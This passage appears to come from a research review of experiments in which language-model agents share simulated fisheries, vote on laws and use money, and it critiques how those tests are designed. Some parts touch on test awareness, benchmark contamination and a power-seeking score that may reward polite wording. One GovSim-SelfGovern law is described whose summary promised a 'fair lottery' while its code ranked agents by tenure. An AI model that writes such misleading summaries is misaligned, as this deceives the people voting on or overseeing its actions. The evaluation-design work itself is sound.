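Telling agents the rule makes success easy to misread. A model that reads about the ten-unit limit and proposes two chests may have solved a word problem much like those in its training text. It has not shown that it would give up a failing store without being told why it fails. Stating the rule also draws attention to the one fact that matters, and might alert the agents that they are in a test. Failure is more informative here, because if agents know about the limit, can use a second chest and still keep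 filling the first, lack of information is not the cause.

When the rule is hidden, villagers who notice the loss and change their store have done what the test is meant to detect. But villagers who keep the store may be attached to it, or may never have tried anything that would reveal the problem.

A middle course is to give agents a record of earlier winters. The prompt could list how much food earlier villagers put in each chest and how much they found in the morning, without stating the limit. The record should include some chests with ten units or fewer, because if it listed only overfilled chests, agents could not tell whether chests have a limit or are always useless.

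| What agents get | If they keep the single chest | If they change it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | They failed to apply or agree on a rule they had read | They may only have solved a stated problem |
| A record of earlier winters | They misread the evidence, ignored it or could not agree | They learned from evidence that others collected |
| Only their own experience | They may also have explored too little | They found the problem themselves and acted on it |

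A general warning that some things may work differently falls between telling agents the rules and leaving them to discover the rules themselves. The ReAct prompt in Mars included such a warning, and *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) goes further by asking agents to find unusual force laws. If researchers use a warning, they should include it in the ordinary village too. Otherwise they can't tell whether agents abandoned the store because it failed or because the warning made them suspicious.

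Researchers can also borrow the comprehension check from Wu and colleagues and ask each villager what would happen to a chest with 15 units in it. The question might reveal the problem, so they should ask a copy of the agent with the same memory and then discard the copy. If the copy answers correctly, the villager has learned the rule, even if it still puts all its food in the full chest. It may be keeping to the old store out of habit or because it has not persuaded the others, and its conversations with them should help show which.

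## Do agents adjust how they share a resource when its dynamics change?

The rotting village is still only a proposal, but researchers have already had language model agents manage many simulated shared fisheries. Most of these fisheries behave like ordinary ones, so we learn more about adaptation from experiments that change something important, such as how fast the fish breed.

### The GovSim fishery

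People tend to overuse a common-pool resource because whoever takes an extra fish keeps all of it, while everyone shares the loss. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates this problem in GovSim. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, learn who caught what, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The game lasts 12 months, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

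The sustainable catch is the largest one that lets the stock return to its present level. If the lake holds S tons and the agents take x, it will hold 2(S − x) next month, which is at least S as long as x is no more than S/2. From a full lake, the agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each. If each agent takes just 2 tons more, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month when they try to take 60. Each agent is still tempted to overfish, because it keeps the whole of any extra ton it takes, while its share of the resulting two-ton loss next month is only 0.4 tons.

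Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 failed to sustain the shared resource. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. With small models such as Llama-3-8B, the resource never lasted past the first month.

Conversation reduced overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues stopped the four most successful models from talking. They also tried "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. When they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, groups survived four months longer on average. But the sentence states the sustainable amount, so the agents don't have to calculate it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves this sentence out of its own GovSim runs because it supplies reasoning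 that the agents should do themselves.

Recent models do better, although the tests differ too much to compare directly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where agents also need seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. When the agents could not make laws, at least one lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and none starved in 52.5%.

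In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) found that groups of four GPT-5, o3 or GPT-4o agents sustained a similar resource in all five runs without talking to each other, while o4-mini groups did so in two. But Borah's game also gives every agent points for what remains in the pool. An agent that takes one unit gains 1 point and loses 0.75, so it has much less incentive to overuse the resource.

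Models released since 2024 may also have been trained on text about GovSim. Piatti and colleagues' paper includes the answer for the fishery, ten tons each, so a perfect score on the original game is no longer good evidence that a model worked it out.

### Three stories with the same mathematics

GovSim has two other scenarios. In one, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, and each sheep eats one hectare a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. The remaining grass or clean water doubles each month, like the fish, so the most they can sustainably use is again half of what there is.

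These scenarios therefore test whether agents are sensitive to wording, not whether they can adapt to new dynamics. An agent that always took a tenth of the stock would do equally well in all three. The models were somewhat sensitive to wording, since they did better in the fishery than in the other two. Piatti and colleagues suggest this may be because the fishery involves only one quantity, whereas the shepherds have to think about both sheep and grass.

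### A house full of trash

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, running each three times. The same models succeeded and failed as before. They then added an "inverse environment", in which five agents share a house where trash piles up. Each agent decides how much trash to carry out, which takes time and effort. The house becomes unlivable if the pile reaches 100 units.

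Curvo and colleagues call the trash scenario mathematically equivalent to the fishery because they kept the same structure and only made the resource harmful. An agent gives something up when it leaves a fish in the lake or carries out a bag of trash, and everyone benefits. But an agent should choose a low number of fish to catch and a high number of bags to carry out, since overfishing ruins the lake and removing trash saves the house.

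The table shows how many months, out of 12, each model's groups survived on average. The middle column shows results for the fishery with the universalization hint.

| Model | Fishery | Fishery with hint | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
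| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

Curvo and colleagues say they ran their new experiments five times per model, but the figures for the trash experiment fit three runs better. For example, Llama-2-7B has a survival rate of 0.3, which could be one success in three, rounded down, but cannot come from five runs.

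Only three of these models sustained the lake without a hint, while eight kept the house livable in every run. Curvo and colleagues relate this to loss aversion, the human tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain. A simpler explanation is that some models tend to choose high numbers whatever the task. Llama-2-13B took more than the sustainable amount every time it fished, and the same habit would have kept the house clean. Qwen2.5-0.5B exceeded that amount in only 16.7% of its catches, the lowest share of any model that failed in the fishery, and was the only model whose house filled up immediately.

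The better models were less consistent in the house than at the lake. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 agents settled on a steady catch when fishing, but in the house they would suddenly carry out much less trash and then make up for it in later months. The two scenarios were meant to have the same dynamics, so this difference shows that agents respond to more than the mathematics of a problem, but not whether they adapt when the dynamics change.

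The agents also proposed different rules in the house than in the fishery. In one conversation, five DeepSeek-V3 agents had agreed to carry out at least 15 units each, but all of them fell short, and together they carried out 50 units instead of 75. They then lowered the minimum to 12 and asked for one volunteer each month to carry out five more. Agents often discussed taking turns like this in the house but never in the fishery, and Curvo and colleagues suggest that they learned it from the way people share household chores. If so, the agents chose a rule that fit the story they were given rather than the problem they had to solve. Turn-taking can suit fishing too, since the best rule in the damaged fishery is to let one agent harvest at a time.

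### Lakes that refill at different speeds

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) changes how fast fish breed in a lake shared by ten agents. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues tell the agents that villagers must eat a certain number of fish a day and will die if their payoff becomes negative, but not how effort turns into fish or how fast the lake refills. They left this out because a model that knows how actions lead to rewards may recall a known strategy instead of working one out.

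The agents have to learn from their own results and those of other villagers. They can punish another villager by reducing their payoff. Each round, every agent proposes a community rule in plain language, and the group votes on which one to adopt.

Fish regrow much more slowly in Gupta and colleagues' lakes than in GovSim's, which can replace half of its capacity in a month. The rich lake can replace at most 15% of its capacity per round, and the poor lake only 5%. Agents who took half the stock each round, as they safely could in GovSim, would reduce the poor lake from 300 fish to 165 after one round and to about 94 after two.

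Each run lasted until the fish stock collapsed, a villager starved or 50 rounds had passed. Some villages began with altruistic beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with selfish ones, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". In the poor lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early either way. In the rich lake, the smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught so little that one of them starved. So whether restraint helped depended on how fast the fish bred.

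DeepSeek-R1 adapted best to the rich lake, often lasting all 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30. In the examples Gupta and colleagues give, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort. DeepSeek-R1 had lowered this to 0.6 by round 10, but GPT-4o didn't reach 0.6 until round 30. By round 40, DeepSeek-R1 was also proposing that villagers pay part of their earnings into a common pool, but the simulation had no way to transfer earnings, so this tax couldn't be collected.

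Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models without voting, without social learning (seeing how well other villagers were doing), or without either. Villages lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only social learning and 27.1 with only voting. Judging by the overall average, they lasted about 23 rounds with both. Seeing others' results may therefore have done some harm when villagers could already vote, perhaps because a villager who overfishes looks successful until the fish run out.

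Willis, Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They simulated populations in which users copied whichever AI assistants earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up poorer.

Gupta and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing whether agents adapt to new dynamics, but each lake refilled at a constant rate throughout a run, and both lakes needed the same type of rule. A limit on fishing effort works in either lake, as long as the villagers set it at the right level.

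### When the stakes change

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead changed what agents stood to lose. Six agents each have 40 units and can contribute to a shared fund over ten rounds. If the fund doesn't reach 120 units, there is some risk that a disaster wipes out everything the agents have kept. If everyone contributes an equal share of 20 units, each agent keeps the other 20. If no one contributes and the risk is 10%, each keeps 36 units on average. Reaching the target leaves the group better off on average only if the risk is above 50%.

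Huynh and colleagues tested five recent models at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100%. Four of the models contributed about 20 units per agent at every level above zero. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing, but it paid about the same at 10% risk as at 90%. The other four models still contributed at zero risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, paid 20 units with or without a risk.

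The prompt may partly explain this, since it told the agents that the group "must" reach the target but did not tell them their own goals. More neutral wording made little difference to most models. Telling agents that only their own payoff mattered had a larger effect. At zero risk, it reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, though Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7. Even with this instruction, only Luna responded much to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

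When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which strategy earned more on average, Haiku, Gemini and Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, but they kept contributing the same amount. A very cautious agent might prefer to contribute 20 units even when the risk is low, but caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk. Researchers who tested only high risks would have seen four of the models cooperate and might have concluded that these models understood the danger.

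### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether elections help agents manage a fishery. Its version of GovSim usually has eight agents and lasts six rounds. After each harvest, the program multiplies the remaining stock by a random number between 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The sustainable catch from a full lake is therefore about 50 units, or 6.25 per agent.

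Four of the agents are candidates whose values range from altruistic to competitive. Each round, they propose fishing policies, and the other agents vote for a candidate. The winner's policy guides the harvest and the discussion, but every agent can still catch as much as it likes.

Across all the models and settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. They also did better on average than groups with a fixed leader, but that average includes fixed leaders whose instructions made them selfish. The table gives the results for eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest.

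| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed leader, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed leader, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed leader, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed leader, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |

In this setting, groups did better with a fixed leader who cared about the group than with an elected one. Elections still helped by making groups less likely to get stuck with a bad leader. Agents mostly voted for altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. In some other settings, certain groups with elections did as well as or better than those with a fixed prosocial leader.

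But the elections may not account for all of the improvement over having no leader. The groups without leaders had only neutral agents, while four of the eight agents in each group with elections were candidates, some of them instructed to value the group's welfare. The candidates fished whether or not they won, and the altruists often took very little. Faulkner and colleagues could separate the two effects by keeping the same candidates and choosing the leader by lot.

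Leadership can also be harmful, depending on the leader's powers. Faulkner and colleagues' leaders could only persuade others, but Borah gave one agent, the "king", the power to act last and take everything that remained. GPT-5 sustained the resource in every run when all the agents were equal, but in none when there was a king.

As a test of a human template, Faulkner and colleagues' experiment covers only the ordinary world, where people would expect elections to help.

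### Dynamics that would defeat quotas or elections

These experiments vary the story, the speed of regrowth, the stakes and the power of leaders. Rehm's GovSim-SelfGovern project also shrinks the lake's capacity during a run. Piatti and colleagues introduced a greedy newcomer after three months, which reduced GPT-4o's survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%. They left sudden shocks and changes in the growth rate to future work. None of these changes makes equal quotas worse than no rule. Even in a shrinking lake, agents can keep sharing the catch equally as long as there is enough to feed them all.

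A small change to GovSim would make the usual quota fail. Suppose the stock doubles only in months when nobody fishes, perhaps because boats disturb the spawning. Five agents who each take ten tons a month would then empty the 100-ton lake in two months. They could have caught the same amount in the first month with no quota, and a smaller monthly quota would only spread the 100 tons over more months. If they instead alternated between catching 50 tons one month and not fishing the next, then emptied the lake over the last two months, they would catch 350 tons in a year.

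Elections would fail if they used up time the agents needed for fishing. For example, a shoal might pass through the lake for only one round each season, and a vote might take up that round. Agents who voted every season would catch nothing, but agents who kept to a standing rule or drew lots beforehand could fish.

Closed seasons and drawing lots are human customs too, so agents that adopted them might only have replaced one human template with another, though they would still have abandoned the one that was failing. GovSim is well suited to testing whether agents adopt closed seasons because its agents can already choose to catch nothing and discuss taking a month off. A researcher would only have to change the rule for how the fish regrow.

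## Can agents rewrite their own rules when the old ones would ruin them?

To replace a failing quota, someone in the group has to notice the problem and propose a new rule, the others have to accept it, and the rule has to take effect. In the original GovSim, agents could only promise each other to fish less. Rehm's version, GovSim-SelfGovern, lets five agents write binding laws for their lake. In two of its three worlds, the lake then shrinks until an equal share of the sustainable catch is too small to live on.

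### Laws written as programs

Each round, the agents fish and discuss, and then each may propose one law as a short program in the language Python. The program can read the state of the lake and change a fixed list of things: catch limits, fines, agents' savings, a common treasury, and whether an agent stays in the game. An equal quota for five agents could look like this:

```python
def equal_quota(world):
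    for agent in world.agents:
        agent.catch_cap = world.capacity / 10
    return world
```

A checker first runs the program on a copy of the world. It rejects laws that crash, create resources from nothing or set a limit so low that an agent without savings would starve. The author gets up to two chances to fix the problem. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and they vote. If a majority approves, the program runs every round until the group repeals or amends it.

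A law written in words does nothing unless agents obey it or another program turns it into an action. Rehm points out that whoever writes that program decides in advance which laws it will recognise, so it may miss an unfamiliar one. If the law is written in code, the simulation applies it directly. Once the quota passes, for example, the simulation enforces the limit and by default confiscates anything an agent catches above it.

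Agents in the Emergence World towns could amend their constitution, and they could also write new tools in code and vote to add them. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution but only one tool, which its agents used six times. Akkil and colleagues note that the number of articles doesn't measure whether agents followed them.

Even laws written in code can fail to do what they appear to do. One group in GovSim-SelfGovern passed a law to top up poor agents' savings but forgot to take the money from the treasury. The law passed the check because no agent was poor enough at the time to trigger a payment, but the checker cancelled every payment that later came due. Voters on another law saw only its summary, which promised a "fair lottery" to decide who would leave, while the code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game.

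The designer's list also limits what agents can invent. It already contains a treasury, quotas and fines, so a group that adopts these has had a strong hint. Agents can't declare a closed season unless every agent has saved enough to live on, because the checker rejects a catch limit of zero for an agent with no savings.

### Three lakes

Five agents each need seven units of fish a round, or 35 in total. As in the original GovSim, the remaining fish double each round, so the sustainable catch is half the lake's capacity.

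One lake stays at 100 units and can supply 50 a round, which is more than five agents need. Another shrinks by up to 15 units a round until it reaches 65. If its agents always take half the capacity, they catch 50, 42.5 and 35 units in the first three rounds and 32.5 in each of the remaining nine. The total is 420, exactly what five agents need for 12 rounds, so they can all survive if they save the early surplus. The last lake shrinks to 56 units and then supplies only 28 a round, enough for four agents. Taking half its capacity each round yields 379.5 units over 12 rounds, 40.5 too few for five agents.

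The equal quota above works in the 100-unit lake, but in the 65-unit lake it would set a limit of 6.5 units from the fourth round. If the agents have no savings, the checker raises this to seven. They then take 35 units a round, and the stock falls from 65 to 60, then 50, then 30. By the seventh round there isn't enough for everyone.

Rehm ran eight models five times in each lake, with and without the power to make laws. A run counts as "no starvation" if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group expels some of its members.

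| Final capacity | Sustainable catch (need: 35) | No starvation, without laws | No starvation, with laws | Someone survives, without laws | Someone survives, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Making laws seems to have helped in the 100-unit lake, but the evidence is weak. Of the 40 matched pairs of runs, 15 had different outcomes, and the group with laws did better in 12 of these. The p-value for this comparison alone is .035. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for the chance that one would look good by luck raises the p-value to .211, above the usual cutoff of .05. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none of its five runs without laws and four with them, while Mistral Small 4 succeeded in three without laws and one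 with them.

In the shrinking lakes, GPT-5.4 Mini's behavior looks most like habit. Its groups succeeded every time in the 100-unit lake. They always lasted eight rounds in the 65-unit lake and seven in the 56-unit lake, whether or not they could make laws. This is roughly what would happen if every agent took seven units a round regardless of the state of the lake.

### Reasoning, a treasury and a single lawgiver

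Rehm then changed one thing at a time in the 56-unit lake, where only one of 40 groups with laws had avoided starvation.

Letting the models reason at length before they proposed and voted raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. All 11 successful groups reduced their membership. Agents also approved 62.0% of proposals, up from 23.6%. GPT-5.4 Mini had never proposed a removal in this lake without extended reasoning. It now proposed five, all of which passed, and three of its five groups avoided starvation.

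Starting with 100 units in the treasury also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Most groups failed even though the treasury held more than twice the 40.5 units the lake couldn't supply. Agents still had to pass a law to share it out. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs, while five of the eight models never did.

When one agent could pass laws on its own, the success rate rose to 15.0%, but the increase could be due to chance (p = .062 before any correction). The agent approved every removal it proposed. But it passed 3.27 laws per run, compared with 3.73 under majority voting and 10.62 with extended reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentrated power from the effect of passing fewer laws.

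### Votes on removing a member

Agents often proposed removing members of the group but rarely agreed to it. In the ordinary runs with laws, across all three lakes, they made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531. They approved 35.4% of catch limits and 23.4% of welfare measures. Laws that would immediately remove an agent named in the preview made up 16.9% of all proposals, but agents approved only 1.6% of these laws.

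Adaptation failed at the voting stage. Agents proposed removing members more often when food was scarce, but were hardly more willing to vote for it. Laws that could remove members made up 13.7% of proposals in the 100-unit lake, where nobody needed to leave, 29.1% in the 65-unit lake and 23.3% in the 56-unit lake. Their approval rates were 2.6%, 2.5% and 3.4%, respectively.

Some of these votes were probably sensible. The 56-unit lake can feed four agents if its stock is healthy, but 91 of the 118 laws there that named someone would have removed at least two members. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. Their group was the only one at the 56-unit lake to avoid starvation without one of Rehm's three changes.

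Self-interest also affected how agents voted. Almost all removal laws used a general rule to determine who would be removed, so the agents who wrote them often learned from the preview who that would be. In the ordinary and treasury runs in the 56-unit lake, agents voted for their own law 66.1% of the time when it would remove only others, and 18.9% of the time when they would be removed themselves.

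### The same law, now or later

Agents were more willing to pass laws that would remove someone only in a future crisis than laws that would remove someone immediately. Rehm tested this by taking a law from one run and changing the stock level at which it took effect. One version removed an agent immediately, and the preview named that agent. Another would remove an agent only if the stock fell to ten units, so the preview showed no removal. Approval was 8.3% for the immediate version and 54.7% for the deferred one.

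In the deferred version, 66.7% of the voters' written reasons mentioned the removal, so they had not simply missed it. Naming the victim wasn't the main factor either, because in a follow-up only 15.0% approved an immediate removal when the preview gave the number of victims but no names.

Rehm concludes that the vote depends largely on how a choice is presented. But deferring a removal changes the choice itself, because the removal may never happen. Across all versions of the game, agents passed 66 laws whose preview named nobody, and only 24 of them were followed by a removal. A voter could reasonably accept a small risk of removal while rejecting a certain one.

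Agents approved deferred removal 49.1% of the time when told the lake could feed everyone and 54.7% when told it couldn't, so high approval doesn't mean that they had adapted to scarcity. The law would probably take effect too late to save the group, because by the time the stock falls to ten units, the lake holds enough food for only one agent.

### How a note changed the votes

In another test, voters considered a law that would immediately remove one agent. Rehm varied how scarce food was, whether the law would remove the voter or another agent, and which note, if any, appeared at the start of the prompt.

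Agents given no note accepted their own removal 4% of the time when food was abundant and 34% when the lake could not feed everyone. When food was scarce, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. In the summary, Rehm calls this the effect of "a single sentence", but each note is a short paragraph. The community note also includes praise for laws that remove members and a promise that sacrifice "will be rewarded". Rehm treats the community note's effect as an upper bound on what framing can do.

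Across all the notes, and without extended reasoning, approval in these votes was also about 50 percentage points higher when the lake could not feed everyone than when food was abundant. Voters learned from the prompt that four agents could survive and five could not, and the law removed no more agents than necessary. In the game, agents had to work this out and write a suitable law before the stock ran down, so part of their failure may have come from poor planning rather than unwillingness to change the rules.

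### Was it attachment to a script?

The results don't show that agents were repeating a familiar human institution. Humans also expel group members in famines, so a group of agents that did this could be repeating a human practice too.

Agents may have refused because their training taught them not to harm others. Whichever note they read, they reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots. When the treasury provided an alternative, proposals to remove members in the 56-unit lake fell from 147 to 49. But telling voters that another agent would not survive its removal lowered approval by only 10 points, and telling them it would leave unharmed changed approval little. A note requiring a documented offence and a prior warning lowered approval by 28 points. The proposed law met neither condition, so these voters may simply have been following the rule they had just read.

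In a cleaner test, agents could save the group without expelling anyone, and nobody would gain from keeping the old rule. The damaged fishery comes closer to this, since one agent can do all the harvesting and share the catch.

Rehm used mostly small or mid-sized models, which also limits the conclusion. Stronger models were available when the results came out in September 2026. Extended reasoning made a large difference, so a more capable model might do better without any change to the institutions. Larger groups could also behave differently. With five members, three votes decide everything, so a law that removes two or more agents passes only if at least one of those agents or every remaining member votes for it.

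### When a good rule becomes harmful

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) changed the agents' incentives without making expulsion the remedy. Six agents received ten tokens a round and could put any of them into a shared pool, which the program multiplied and divided equally. The group gained half of what it contributed when the multiplier was 1.5 and lost a quarter when it was 0.75.

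Some groups had no rules. Others started with a blank constitution and voted on written amendments every ten rounds. A third set had to follow a constitution that an automated search had found for the 1.5 multiplier. This constitution told everyone to contribute all ten tokens and punish those who didn't. The score combines productivity, survival and harm.

| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Fixed constitution |
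|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The fixed constitution was the best arrangement at a multiplier of 1.5, but at 0.75 groups did better with no rules. Groups that wrote their own rules beat those without rules at every multiplier. Niranjani and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents' rules tracked their incentives. But most of the improvement at low multipliers also appeared in groups with no rules, so it probably came from how individual agents played. The agents never proposed paying to punish others in 30 runs across three games, although the search found that this helped when cooperation was worthwhile.

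These groups wrote new rules for a game whose multiplier they could see from the start. No group was given the fixed constitution at a multiplier of 0.75 along with the power to repeal it. That setup would directly test whether agents abandon a harmful inherited rule, and it would need little new software.

### Laws that nobody carries out

Several other simulations let agents debate laws without having to live under them. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) asked models to propose and vote on rules for four dilemmas about regulating AI, with ten points for a winning proposal. Five copies of Llama 2 voted for their own proposals 87% of the time, while no model in mixed groups did so more than 44% of the time. These results give some evidence of how models campaign, but the models faced no consequences for passing a bad law.

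Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, collected 40 constitutions that models had drafted for a community of AI agents. Most of the 627 clauses combined ideas from human law with technical vocabulary. The models added some rules with no close human equivalent, but they treated an AI's ability to modify itself much like human learning and did not work out what else self-modification would change. The drafts don't show whether the models would revise a constitution that was hurting them.

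In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) gave 17 agents elections, parties and crises. A charter of principles and an AI mediator reduced a score for power-seeking from 1.85 to 0.45. But the score counts suspicious language, so it could have fallen because the agents learned to speak more politely.

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates labour disputes between workers and a company. Workers' average welfare was 67.5 when new laws could emerge and 58.8 when there was no legal system. But other parts of the simulation, not the workers or the company, wrote the laws and judged the cases, so the experiment can't show whether the two sides would have reformed the rules themselves.

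### Changing how rules are made

Rehm's agents could change almost any law about fishing, but they could not change majority voting. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) uses Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules. A catch limit governs daily action, majority voting governs how the group changes that limit, and a third level governs how the group could replace majority voting. In GovSim-SelfGovern, only the designer controls the third level. Rehm also chose the single lawgiver.

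The game Nomic, which inspired Hota and Jokinen's NomicLaw, is built around letting players amend the rules for amending rules. NomicLaw's agents could not do this. Rehm suggests letting agents rewrite the list of things their laws can change. A simpler start would be to add the voting threshold to that list, so that a group could replace majority vote with unanimity or let a lottery decide who leaves.

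The timing of such a change could matter. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on a rule while they don't know how it will affect them. The votes on Rehm's deferred law fit this idea. Voters approved it about equally often whether it would remove them or someone else (55.0% and 54.4%), but when the ballot named the future victim, approval fell to 13.9% for their own removal and only to 51.3% for another agent's. A group might therefore agree in the first round to a lottery that it would reject once it knew who had lost.

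Agents that keep majority voting while it ruins them are not necessarily attached to democracy. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) considers voters who avoid changing their voting rule because they expect any change to end in dictatorship. Agents with that fear might keep majority voting even if they fully understood the harm it was doing. Researchers could test for this fear by letting agents adopt a new voting rule for a few rounds, after which the old one would automatically return.

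## Do agents use money and markets only where these are of use?

Money is easier to test than majority voting. It is hard to know in advance when voting will help a group, but economists have worked out which problem money solves and what else could solve it. A designer can therefore build one world where agents need money and another where creating it is wasted effort.

### Three traders who cannot swap

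*On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1989) studies an economy in which each person makes one good, wants another and meets others at random to trade. Suppose Ada makes cloth and wants salt, Ben makes fish and wants cloth, and Cleo makes salt and wants fish. In any pair, only one person wants what the other makes, so no swap gives both what they want.

They can solve this if somebody accepts a good just to trade it on. Ben could trade fish to Cleo for salt, then trade the salt to Ada for cloth. Salt would then be a medium of exchange, which people accept because others will take it.

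Fish could do the same job if Ada gave Ben cloth for fish and then gave Cleo the fish for salt. The choice between salt and fish depends partly on storage. Suppose each trader can hold one item at a time and loses 0.1 points a round for storing salt, 1 for cloth and 20 for fish. Ben would lose fewer points a round as soon as it swapped fish for salt. Ada would lose 19 more points a round if it swapped cloth for fish.

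Ada might still gain from taking the fish. In a large village with equal numbers of each kind of trader, those like Cleo always hold salt but accept only fish for it. Those like Ben hold salt half the time and accept cloth. In each round, Ada therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of getting salt if it holds fish, but only a 1 in 6 chance if it holds cloth. If Ada is patient, it should take the fish when the additional 1 in 6 chance is worth more than 19 points. If Ada values salt at 100 points, the additional chance is worth 16.7 points, so Ada should keep its cloth. If Ada values salt at 500 points, the additional chance is worth 83.3 points, so Ada should take the fish.

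Economists call the outcome "fundamental" if traders accept only what they want or what is cheaper to store, and "speculative" if some accept a good that costs more to store because it is easier to trade. Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues write in *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* that shells are generally more likely than pigs to become money. But beliefs matter too. Kiyotaki and Wright found that even an object nobody can consume may circulate as money.

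### A record instead of coins

Kocherlakota (1998) argues in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* that such objects serve only as a memory of who has given what to whom. Suppose the three villagers must immediately use any goods they receive, so salt can't circulate, but Cleo has a coin. Cleo pays Ben the coin for fish, Ben pays Ada for cloth, and Ada pays Cleo for salt. Everyone has what they wanted, and Cleo has the coin again. The coin only showed Ada that Ben had supplied somebody with fish, and Cleo that Ada had supplied somebody with cloth.

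A complete public record would show the same things. Ben gives Cleo fish. Ada looks up Ben's gift and gives him cloth, and Cleo looks up Ada's gift and gives her salt. A villager who takes without giving gets nothing later, just as a villager who refuses to sell earns no coins. Kocherlakota shows that in three standard models of money, a record known to everyone can achieve any distribution of goods that money can, without any new way to enforce promises.

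A record can even do better than money. *Money Is Memory* (Dentler, 2026) explains that money is only a limited memory when traders meet at random, as in Kiyotaki and Wright's model. For example, a villager with no coins may have refused to help anyone, or may not have met anybody who wanted fish. The purse is empty in both cases, so only a record can show which happened.

Sometimes a record reveals too much. Kocherlakota gives the example of a health insurer that sees a customer's full history of medical purchases, infers a risk of heart disease and refuses cover. The result also shows only that villagers can keep exchanging gifts once everyone expects them to, not that they will ever start, and this limit matters for a test with agents.

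### The perfect-ledger world

This theory provides two worlds for the test. In the forgetful village, Ada, Ben and Cleo have no memory or record of earlier meetings. In the ledger village, all three can freely read a complete and accurate list of past gifts.

Suppose a villager loses 2 points by making a good, and the villager who wants it gains 10 by receiving it. Each round, Ben meets Cleo, then Ben meets Ada, then Ada meets Cleo. If one villager makes the good the other wants at every meeting, the group gains 24 points a round. Any villager can mint a lasting coin for 60 points. The table shows what the group would gain over 12 rounds.

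| Arrangement | Forgetful village | Ledger village |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives anything | 0 | 0 |
| One coin circulates | 228 | 228 |
| Villagers give to those with a good record | Impossible | 288 |

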